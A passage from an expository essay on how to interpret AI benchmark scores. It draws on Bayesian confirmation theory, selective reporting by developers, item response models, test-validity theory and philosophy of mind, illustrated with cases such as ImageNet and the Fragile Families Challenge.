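| Or instead a low score on new questions | 0.59 | 0.15 |

Bayesians disagree about how to measure the strength of evidence. The trusting reader's probability rises by 0.57 after the published questions and by 0.12 after the new ones, so by that measure the published score was almost five times as strong, even though the two scores had the same likelihood ratio. Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II* that the rival measures always give the same answer about whether a result confirms a claim, but can differ drastically on how much one result matters compared with another. The likelihood ratio suits benchmark scores because it does not depend on what the reader already believed about the claim.

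### Who takes the blame for a low score

Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction refutes a claim and its auxiliary assumptions only as a group. Bayesians say that the failure also shifts the probability of each one, by an amount they can calculate.

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.7 that a model has some ability and 0.5 that the testing was adequate, meaning that the prompt, tools, token limit and answer key were all good enough. Suppose also that the two are independent, and that a low score is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. Before the test, the reader gives 0.35 to both being true, 0.35 to the model having the ability but the testing being inadequate, 0.15 to the testing being adequate but the model lacking the ability, and 0.15 to neither being true. A low score rules out the first case, and the other three probabilities are divided by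 their total, 0.65, so that they sum to 1. The probability that the model has the ability falls from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, and the probability that the testing was adequate falls from 0.5 to 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23.

The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this kind of calculation to the history of astronomy. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained why the moon was slowly speeding up in its orbit, and astronomers counted this as a triumph for Newton. Then John Couch Adams found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, and the theory no longer fitted the observations. Astronomers treated this as only a minor embarrassment. They kept the theory and gave up the assumption that tides and other physical influences on the earth's rotation were too weak to matter.

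This looks like a double standard, but Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that it was rational. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about the earth's rotation a prior of 0.6. He also estimates that theories able to produce such a speeding-up made up only about 2% of the probability that astronomers gave to Newton's rivals. If *r* is that share, his formula is

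posterior odds on the theory = prior odds on the theory / (1 + *r* × prior odds on the assumption)

The theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the assumption's falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. Almost every rival theory had the same difficulty with the moon, so abandoning Newton's theory would not have helped. Even if the priors are swapped, the assumption loses far more, falling from 0.9 to 0.07 while the theory falls from 0.6 to 0.56. Dorling concludes that the less probable hypothesis need not take most of the blame, and that how well the alternatives fit the result matters more.

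Dorling contrasts Newton with Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Most rival theories implied that living standards would rise, so when they did, the result badly damaged Marx's theory. A low benchmark score is more like the Marx case, because it is what we would expect from a model without the ability. The benchmark example above corresponds to *r* = 1 in Dorling's formula.

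That example still favors the claim that the model has the ability, since it treats a low score as equally likely from an able model tested poorly and from a model without the ability. A poor prompt often lowers a score by only a few points. If poor testing would give an able model so low a score only one time in four, and a model without the ability would always score low, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 0.7 to 0.23 and the probability that the testing was adequate falls from 0.5 to 0.39, so the low score now counts more against the ability than against the testing.

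Colin Howson and Peter Urbach did much to popularise Dorling's solution (Hartmann, 2024). Mayo (1996) quotes their claim that Bayes' theorem answers "the questions left unanswered by Lakatos". Lakatos could judge a rescue only later, by its results, whereas with Bayes' theorem scientists can calculate at once how much probability the core of their programme has lost. On the Bayesian account, protecting a theory from a failed prediction can also be reasonable. Such a rescue led to the discovery of Neptune, although, as Gershman (2019) observes, psychologists commonly regard this resistance as a flaw in human reasoning.

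Michael Strevens proposed a different calculation in 2001. It isolates the effect of learning that the claim and the assumption cannot both be true from anything else the result implies about either. It gives the same figures of 0.54 and 0.23, because that example contains no other effect. When the claim and the assumption are independent, his rule always favours whichever was more probable to begin with. With Dorling's swapped priors, it would lower Newton's theory from 0.6 to 0.13 and the assumption only from 0.9 to 0.78, reversing Dorling's verdict. The verdicts differ because the moon's motion also counted directly against the assumption, which Strevens's rule leaves out. Nearly every rival theory had failed when combined with that assumption. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares the two approaches and favours Dorling's. Someone deciding what to believe after a low score needs the total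 effect, so Dorling's calculation is more useful here, although it requires more estimates.

Mayo rejects both. She calls the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem" because anyone can pick numbers afterwards that justify what the scientists did. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that such reconstructions do not show which hypothesis we should blame, and that scientists often find out by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately.

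A Bayesian can explain why her advice is good. In the benchmark example, an audit that found the testing adequate would reduce the probability of the ability from 0.54 to zero. An audit that found it inadequate would return the probability to 0.7, its value before the test. This is why OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench tasks were more useful than further runs on the same tasks would have been.

### Scores that developers choose to publish

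The calculations so far assume that readers see every result. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied which results developers choose to show. They collected every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcing 139 model releases in 2025, and counted 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, featured in fewer than half of the announcements. The researchers think the developers probably have other scores, and describe the highlighted ones as a curated subset.

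Selective reporting lowers the likelihood ratio of a high score. Suppose, as before, that a model with neither the ability nor the answers has a 0.05 chance of a high score on any one benchmark. If its developer runs ten independent benchmarks, it has a 40% chance of at least one high score. An able model is almost certain to get one. If the developer announces only the best result, the ratio drops from 16 to about 2.5, and the trusting reader's final belief is 0.52 instead of 0.87. Real benchmarks of the same ability overlap, so the ratio would usually drop less.

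The discount depends on the developer's rule for publishing. If the developer ran only one test and would have kept quiet about a low score, the high score keeps its full ratio of 16, because an able model had a 0.8 chance of producing it and an unable model had a 0.05 chance. But if the developer ran ten tests and would have announced every high score, a single announced high score is strong evidence against the ability, because an able model would be expected to produce about eight. Readers seldom know how many tests a developer ran or which rule it followed.

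The figures from Baack and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's quality does not decide whether developers highlight it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after the report. The figures do not show that developers hide bad results. The data contain no unpublished scores, and a developer may highlight an unusual benchmark because it tests a new feature.

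Selection can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. Epoch AI's check of developers' GPQA scores could not cover scores that developers never released. On some other benchmarks the numbers themselves are in doubt. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test of language models, reports that outside testers have sometimes got lower scores than the models' creators did.

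A developer can also choose which model to report for each benchmark. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the "results were fudged a little bit" for the company's Llama 4 family and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, high scores in several subjects would not show that any one model was good at all of them.

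Announcing the tests in advance would largely solve the problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological risks with the STREAM standard and found that reporting practices varied considerably. Like STREAM, it recommends that developers register in advance which results would signal a higher risk. A Bayesian would also want them to register how likely each result is if the model is dangerous and how likely it is if the model is not.

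### Estimating ability from individual answers

A plain percentage treats every question alike. Item response models, which psychologists developed for human exams, treat a model's ability as an unobserved quantity and estimate it together with the properties of the questions. In the two-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for one with a discrimination of 2. The one-parameter version, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives every question the same discrimination, so that only the gap between ability and difficulty matters.

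Such a model gives the probability of any pattern of right and wrong answers at each level of ability, which is the likelihood that Bayes' theorem requires. A question yields *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) of information about ability, where *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the AI model's chance of getting it right. Information is greatest at *p* = 0.5, which is why *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) searches for questions that an AI model passes about half the time. If all questions have equal discrimination, 198 questions that an AI model gets right 96% of the time locate its ability about as precisely as 30 questions that it gets right half the time. GPT-6 Astra is roughly in the former position on GPQA Diamond.

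Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the two-parameter model to choose questions during a test. They started with prior distributions for all the quantities, then estimated every question's difficulty and discrimination from the published answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many stages of their training. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's ability and picked the question that would yield the most information at that level.

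With ten questions per benchmark, this method predicted how a model would rank on another benchmark of the same capability with roughly half the error of using the percentage correct on ten random questions. It also avoided faulty questions, because these tend not to separate strong models from weak ones well. A random draw of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive draw. The program can also stop once the uncertainty is small enough. For one model on one benchmark, that took about 20 questions early in training and over 80 midway through.

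The method works less well for models stronger than the ones used to fit it. Hofmann and colleagues explain that any questions that none of the 102 models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot show which are harder. The method also works less well for unusual models, which is why *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, left out systems that developers had heavily tuned to one benchmark.

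Some evaluations record only whether an answer is right, while others record the probability that the language model gave to the correct option. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combines both kinds of data in a single two-parameter model and reports a standard error for each estimate. In the simulations, adding language models with recorded probabilities improved the estimates of the question parameters more efficiently than adding language models with only right-or-wrong answers. Adding the noisier right-or-wrong data to an already precise sample could even make the estimates worse.

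They also explain why standard errors for AI systems need care. A human exam may have very many candidates, but a benchmark often has results from only tens or hundreds of distinct models, so estimates of its questions' properties are less precise. Testing the same model again reduces noise but doesn't add a new candidate. Many models are also related, which violates the assumption that candidates are independent.

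Takayama and Shimizu applied their method to MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found that estimated abilities shifted systematically with the testing protocol. They define "ability" as performance within one benchmark and protocol, and warn against reading it as general intelligence or competence in reasoning. A small standard error on a model's ability, θ, therefore does not show that θ measures reasoning. A model that has memorised the answers will have a high estimated ability, and the estimate may be very precise.

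### Objections to the Bayesian account

The most familiar objection is that priors are arbitrary. With a likelihood ratio of 16, a sceptic who starts at 0.05 ends at 0.46, while an enthusiast who starts at 0.7 ends at 0.97. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians themselves disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which they usually take to mean spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. But it is hard to say what the possibilities are for a language model. The prior for "reasons" is 0.5 if the only alternative is "does not reason", but one third if the alternatives are "remembers" and "exploits cues in the options".

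Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, reply that a prior at least makes an assumption visible, so that others can challenge it. They add that every analysis involves choices that the data do not settle, such as which data to analyse and which family of statistical models to fit. Somebody who reports only a percentage has still chosen the benchmark, the prompt and the token limit. The reply is fair, but it justifies a prior only if the person using that prior gives reasons for it. A reader can also avoid much of the difficulty by reporting the likelihood ratio and letting others supply their own priors.

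The likelihoods are often harder to defend than the priors. Nobody has a large sample of models known to lack an ability, so nobody can count how many of them score highly anyway. The 0.05 in the contamination example is an assumption, and changing it to 0.2 would cut the trusting reader's ratio from 16 to 4.

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour raised another objection, that on the Bayesian account evidence people already have cannot support a new theory. By 1915 astronomers had known for more than fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's new theory explained the drift, and most physicists think that this supported the theory. But the drift was already certain, and conditionalizing on something with a probability of 1 leaves every probability unchanged.

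One answer is to ask how much learning of the drift would have raised the theory's probability for someone who did not already know about it, though it can be hard to say what else that person would believe. Another is that physicists learned something new in 1915, which was that Einstein's theory implies the drift. This second answer requires a version of Bayesianism for people who do not see every logical consequence of their beliefs, because the standard version assumes that they do.

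Benchmark scores raise the same problem whenever someone proposes an explanation of a result that is already public. In practice, people may also mistakenly count a high score twice, by setting a prior of 0.3 with the score in mind and then multiplying the odds by 16.

The most serious objection in AI evaluation concerns hypotheses that nobody has thought of. To calculate P(E | not C), a reader must average over all the ways in which the claim could be false. Before auditors examined SWE-Bench Pro, few readers would have listed tests that accept half-finished code as a possible explanation of a high score. Dorling set aside some of the probability of Newton's rivals for unknown theories, and readers of benchmarks can do the same. If the trusting reader allows a 10% chance of some unforeseen shortcut with a 0.8 probability of producing a high score, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 6.4,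 and the final probability from 0.87 to 0.73. But the 10% is a guess, and no calculation can show that it is large enough. A similar allowance limits how much reassurance a long run of clean safety tests can give.

### When readers converge

Bayesians usually answer worries about priors by saying that evidence eventually outweighs them. After one high score, the sceptic assigned the claim a probability of 0.46 and the enthusiast 0.97. A second high score, also with a likelihood ratio of 16, raises these to 0.93 and 0.998. Mathematicians have proved general theorems showing that, as results accumulate, people with different priors will almost certainly come to agree on the truth.

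The theorems have conditions, though. Everyone must give the true hypothesis a prior above zero, because no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of zero. The rival hypotheses must give different probabilities to the results. The results must also come from a process whose long-run frequencies converge, and people must agree on how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Even then, the theorems only describe the long run, and a benchmark may be obsolete before enough results come in.

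Contamination can violate the second of these conditions. In the contamination example, an able model and a model that has seen the answers are equally likely to get high scores. If a leak would have covered every published benchmark, no number of high scores on those benchmarks could raise the suspicious reader's belief above 0.46. Only a different kind of test, such as newly written questions, could raise it further.

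Disagreement about likelihoods is worse, because more evidence can move people's beliefs further apart. For example, a model might match a benchmark's answer key almost perfectly even though the key contains many errors. An optimist keeps the earlier probabilities for such a result, 0.8 if the model has the ability and 0.05 if not. A critic argues that a model that worked out its own answers would often disagree with a faulty key, while a model without the ability would probably have memorised it. The critic therefore gives a near-perfect match a probability of 0.4 with the ability and 0.8 without it. Both start with a belief of 0.3 that the model has the ability and apply Bayes' theorem correctly, but the optimist's belief rises to 0.87 and the critic's falls to 0.18.

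More tests of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement between the optimist and the critic. Suppose the model gets near-perfect scores on four out of five such benchmarks over a long series. The optimist expects that rate from an able model, and the critic expects it from one that has memorised the answer keys. The optimist therefore becomes almost certain that the model is able, while the critic becomes almost certain that it has memorised the keys. Both now give a probability of 0.8 to a near-perfect score on the next benchmark.

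## The interpretive account: the reading of a score must be argued for

Two people who apply Bayes' theorem correctly to the same scores may still never agree, because each has to decide what a score might mean before working out how far to revise a belief. People who write exams for humans have argued about that decision for decades, in work known as validity theory.

The joint standards of the American professional bodies for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, define validity as how well theory and evidence back up what someone takes the scores to mean, given the use they have in mind. On this view, a test is valid or invalid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Passing the written part of a driving test is good evidence that someone knows the road signs, but poor evidence that they can park. Similarly,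 a GPQA score might be good evidence of how a model will do on more GPQA questions, but poor evidence that it reasons.

### Kane's two steps

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), the measurement specialist Michael Kane turned this view into a two-step procedure. Anyone who wants to rely on the scores first sets out an argument that leads from the test responses to the conclusion, including every inference and assumption. They then check whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible.

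Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the procedure to machine learning. They summarise it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where F is a set of models, M(F) is the measurement of their performance, A is a set of assumptions and I is the inference that someone wants to draw. This reverses the direction of Duhem's argument, in which a claim and its assumptions implied a result. Here the result and the assumptions together imply the claim. If an assumption turns out to be false, the claim loses its support, but it may still be true.

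Freiesleben and Zezulka break ambitious inferences into smaller ones that recur in many arguments, and give conditions that are enough to justify each:

| Sub-inference | What it adds | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would do as well on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, sampled independently from one distribution, and numerous enough |
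| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data, and scores under one marking rule are informative about scores under others |
| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at the task itself, as people understand it | The problem captures the task, the data represent its categories, and the marking rule reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do better | The models are varied enough, the data plentiful enough, and the relevant facts measured |
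| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups, and has no bad wider effects |

Their first case is ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as a measure of general progress in image classification. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but ranked in the same order. The marking rule was also generous because it allowed five guesses, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as a perfect answer for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they would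 be wrong elsewhere.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Their other case starts from low scores. In 2017 sociologists ran a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to predict how teenagers' lives were going at age 15. The data came from a survey that had followed 4,242 American families since the children's birth. Competitors submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades and material hardship, meaning whether the household had been short of necessities. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. The best models scored 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a caregiver's lay-off.

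The conclusion that life outcomes are unpredictable is a "cannot" claim about every possible model and dataset. To reach it from the scores, a researcher needs the first four sub-inferences in the table.

Generalisation is well supported, because the outcomes came from a wave of the survey that competitors had not seen. Extrapolation has weaker support. Studies of reoffending and long-term unemployment also found low predictability, but a study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale. The step to "life outcomes" in general is weaker still, because the survey deliberately concentrated on unmarried parents in large cities, who were poorer than average, and because 15 is a volatile age.

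The predictability step is the weakest. The models were varied, but they had to learn from 12,942 facts about each of only a few thousand families. Another research team interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had got wrong, and found that the survey had missed some relevant facts. One child had done better than predicted because of a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey did not record.

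Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably beat chance but stay poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. Even this claim could matter to a government that wants to allocate help by algorithm. Claims about what AI systems cannot do involve a step much like the predictability step, except that the untested possibilities are better prompts and tools.

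### Three theories of what a construct is

"Reasoning" is harder to define than "school grades". In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three theories of what it takes to measure something like reasoning.

The oldest comes from Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which held that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of lawlike relations that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Psychologists expect people who reason well to continue number sequences correctly, follow syllogisms and have good working memory, but not to be especially good at reading emotions. A test measures reasoning if its scores show this pattern.

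Samuel Messick, starting in 1989, and later Kane shifted the emphasis from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. In their inferential theory, validation means judging whether evidence justifies those conclusions, which does not require settling whether reasoning exists as a separate thing. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 that this had made validity far too broad. On their causal theory, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. Validity is then a property of the test. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature because heat makes the liquid expand, regardless of what anyone infers from the reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the causal and inferential theories can coexist, because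 the causal theory is about what exists and the inferential theory is about what we are entitled to believe.

Freiesleben prefers the network for language models. The causal theory requires evidence that a model's reasoning ability exists as something inside the model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben considers the results for higher-level abilities too fragmentary. The inferential theory avoids this problem, but it gives researchers little help in deciding what they mean by "reasoning". A network requires them to define the term before they write any questions.

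Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used theory of human abilities that puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build benchmarks for the tasks, combine them into a weighted score for reasoning, and check whether that score correlates with scores for other capabilities as the theory implies. This is easier with models than with people because people tire of taking tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same standard to mathematics. A model's ability to solve mathematical problems is not by itself evidence of a separate capability called mathematical reasoning. The scores on mathematical benchmarks would also have to correlate with one another and be distinguishable from scores on other kinds of benchmark.

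Borsboom replies that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability, but a foot gauge does not measure reading. Similarly, scores on two benchmarks might rise together only because larger models do better at both. Freiesleben answers that if an attribute does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so their absence counts against the test. That is reasonable, but it means the network is more useful for identifying bad measures than for showing that a measure is good.

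Applying a map of human abilities to language models is also risky. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one, but wants to start with the human one because users will understand "reasoning" as they do when talking about people.

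Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, replies for the inferential side that a law firm that wants to know whether an AI product will write sound memos needs evidence about memos rather than a theory of reasoning. Even a well-supported network would not show that lawyers catch the product's mistakes. Reynolds agrees that anyone who claims that the model reasons needs further support, perhaps from a network. Kane, too, thought that inferences about theoretical constructs usually require one. The two sides disagree more about how often anyone needs to claim that a model reasons than about what such a claim requires.

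Burden is less strict about constructs than Borsboom. Gravity is a construct too, and nobody objects to saying that gravity pulls things down. Burden holds that treating a construct as real is justified when people agree on what it means and tests of it are valid, especially when those tests predict future performance.

### Rival descriptions of the same answers

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman set a puzzle that shows why appealing to prediction is harder than it looks. Suppose that every emerald examined before some moment *t* is green. This seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and was examined before *t*, or if it is blue and was not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined before *t* is therefore grue as well as green. But if all emeralds are grue, the next one, first examined after *t*, will be blue.

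The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition refers to a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue", and with "bleen" for the reverse case, would need a date to define "green".

Reynolds points out that benchmark scores have the same problem, even when no invented words are involved. Suppose a model answers legal questions correctly when each question comes with the texts it needs. Its success could reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about supplied texts, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item the model was scored on, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo and the model has to find the current law itself. More questions of the original kind, however many, may not help to choose between the descriptions because,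 in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio for any two of them is 1.

Goodman's own solution, which he called "entrenchment", was to prefer words that people have used successfully in past predictions. "Green" has a far better record than "grue". Entrenchment helps less with AI, because "reasoning" has an excellent record in predictions about people but a short and mixed one in predictions about language models. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient, and recommends that evaluators state what they are extending the result to and then test the differences most likely to make the extension fail.

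### Sound inferences that do not join up

Most arguments from a benchmark to a practical decision have several steps, often with evidence from different organisations. Kane wrote that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds adds that strong links may not form a chain at all:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence for an inference C is good enough for its purpose, and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then drawing C₂ from the conclusion of C₁. Both inferences can be sound even if their combination is not.

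An argument from a score can fail because the findings it combines leave a necessary step untested. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a research tool. These findings don't show that the reviewed memos are nearly always sound. If the tool overlooks a controlling case in 20% of requests and the lawyers don't run their own search, a fifth of the memos will be seriously defective. Both findings would still be true, because the benchmark did not test searching and the study of lawyers did not count omissions.

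Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and, despite the trusted databases, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for each. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

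The other kind of failure is harder to spot because the links do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. One study may estimate how benchmark scores relate to defects in drafts, P(D | B), and another how often defects survive review, P(Z | D). But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review for a system with that particular score. The simpler figure is a safe substitute only if the score makes no further difference once we know about the draft.

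Suppose a strong system and a weak one each write 100 memos. The strong one produces 10 defective drafts and the weak one 50, and lawyers catch 54 of the 60, or 90%. If that rate held for each system, the lawyers would miss one defective memo from the strong system and five from the weak one. But the weak system mostly invents citations, which are easy to catch, while the strong one mostly leaves out cases, which is harder to notice. If the lawyers catch 49 of the weak system's defective drafts and five of the strong system's, they miss five from the strong system and only one from the weak one.

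Reynolds recommends that a firm test the whole procedure on its own work. In a hypothetical example, an Ontario employment-law practice wants to use an AI tool for two kinds of request, with a lawyer checking every memo. The practice decides in advance to accept the tool for each kind only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a substantive defect, and if none contains an untraceable citation.

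| Request | Defective memos | 95% bound on the defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this termination clause enforceable? | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

These invented results would justify using the tool for termination clauses under ordinary conditions. They would not confirm that the underlying model has "legal reasoning", or even that its benchmark score predicts good memos, since the firm tested only one system. The local study replaces the argument from the benchmark instead of completing it. Local testing is often better for a user, but it has to be repeated for each new use. General capability claims are appealing because they would make that repetition unnecessary.

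### How benchmark-makers defend their interpretations

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark makers justify their claims about what their benchmarks measure. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these, kept 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

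Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the makers chose items solely because the data were easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

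The last figure is generous, because a paper could count by offering some evidence without the full argument Kane describes. The judgements also involved some discretion. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

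- Define the phenomenon, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
- Measure nothing else, for example by checking whether models fail only because of the answer format.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Prepare for contamination, for instance by keeping some items private.
- Report uncertainty when comparing models.
- Study the errors that models make.
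- Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the phenomenon.

The third recommendation is easy to break without noticing. The AIME mathematics competition does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that scores well on them may do worse on the same problems with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues also apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wrote new problems and stated what they wanted to measure, but they kept no private items and did not analyse errors. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics. They are less satisfied with the inference from that performance to "logical reasoning", which its makers did not explain well enough. Such different judgements of the same benchmark are to be expected if validity belongs to interpretations of scores.

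### Davidson and Dennett on having a mind

Kane's approach leaves open whether a model's actual ability to reason could differ from what the evidence justifies us in saying about it. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held a stronger view about mental attributes. They held, roughly, that to have a belief is to be a creature that the best interpretation credits with that belief.

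Davidson imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter can see which sentences they accept and in what circumstances, but has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time. If someone accepts a sentence whenever it rains, the sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is out and the speaker is constantly mistaken. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that people are mostly right and mostly consistent, which Davidson called the principle of charity. In his view, a creature that nobody could interpret as largely rational would have no beliefs at all, so charity is more than a working assumption. He also held that a fully informed interpreter could find out everything there is to know about what someone believes.

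Dennett argued that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see which pieces are under threat. He called this the intentional stance, and held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail in this way is a true believer. He thought the patterns this stance picks out are real, so beliefs are not a fiction, and that anyone who ignored those patterns would have to do vastly more work to make the same predictions.

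On a view like this, a model reasons if the best interpretation of everything it does and would do treats it as reasoning. Unlike Borsboom's theory, this view doesn't require anyone to find a part of the model that is its reasoning ability. But the interpretation has to cover far more than one benchmark. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the names in it, it is hard to interpret the model as having reasoned its way to the first answer. Davidson set a stricter standard when he wrote about Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine. He argued that text alone is not enough, because an interpreter also needs to see how the machine's words connect with things in the world.

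Two interpretations might fit all the evidence equally well. Davidson compared such cases to Celsius and Fahrenheit, which record the same temperatures differently, so their users have nothing to disagree about. Dennett went further in *Real Patterns* (1991), allowing that two interpretations could differ substantially, and even make different predictions on some occasions, without any deeper fact that made one of them correct. People might then reasonably choose the one whose mistakes would harm them less.

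If that is right, "it reasons" and "it matches patterns" could turn out to be equally good descriptions of a model, and the question of which is true would have no answer. But they would have to fit all the model's behaviour equally well, including behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Goodman's two descriptions fit the emeralds examined so far equally well, but the next emerald can fit only one of them. Two people who agree on a benchmark score but disagree about what it shows are usually in a similar position. Further tests could still favour one description, so they cannot yet conclude that the question has no answer.

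The philosopher Ned Block objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would talk like an intelligent person, but most of us would deny that it was intelligent. Dennett replied that no such machine could exist, because there are far too many possible conversations. That reply doesn't work for a fixed benchmark like GPQA, whose complete answer key is only 448 letters long.

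### Do interpretations ever fail?

A critic could say that the interpretive account lets any interpretation survive. The last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to narrow the claim to fit the evidence and then repeat the steps. A developer whose claim about "reasoning" meets an objection could narrow it to "scientific reasoning", then to "reasoning about multiple-choice science questions", without ever admitting a mistake.

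Some interpretations have still failed. The Fragile Families scores did not support the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, and the evidence that refuted it came partly from interviews separate from the benchmark.

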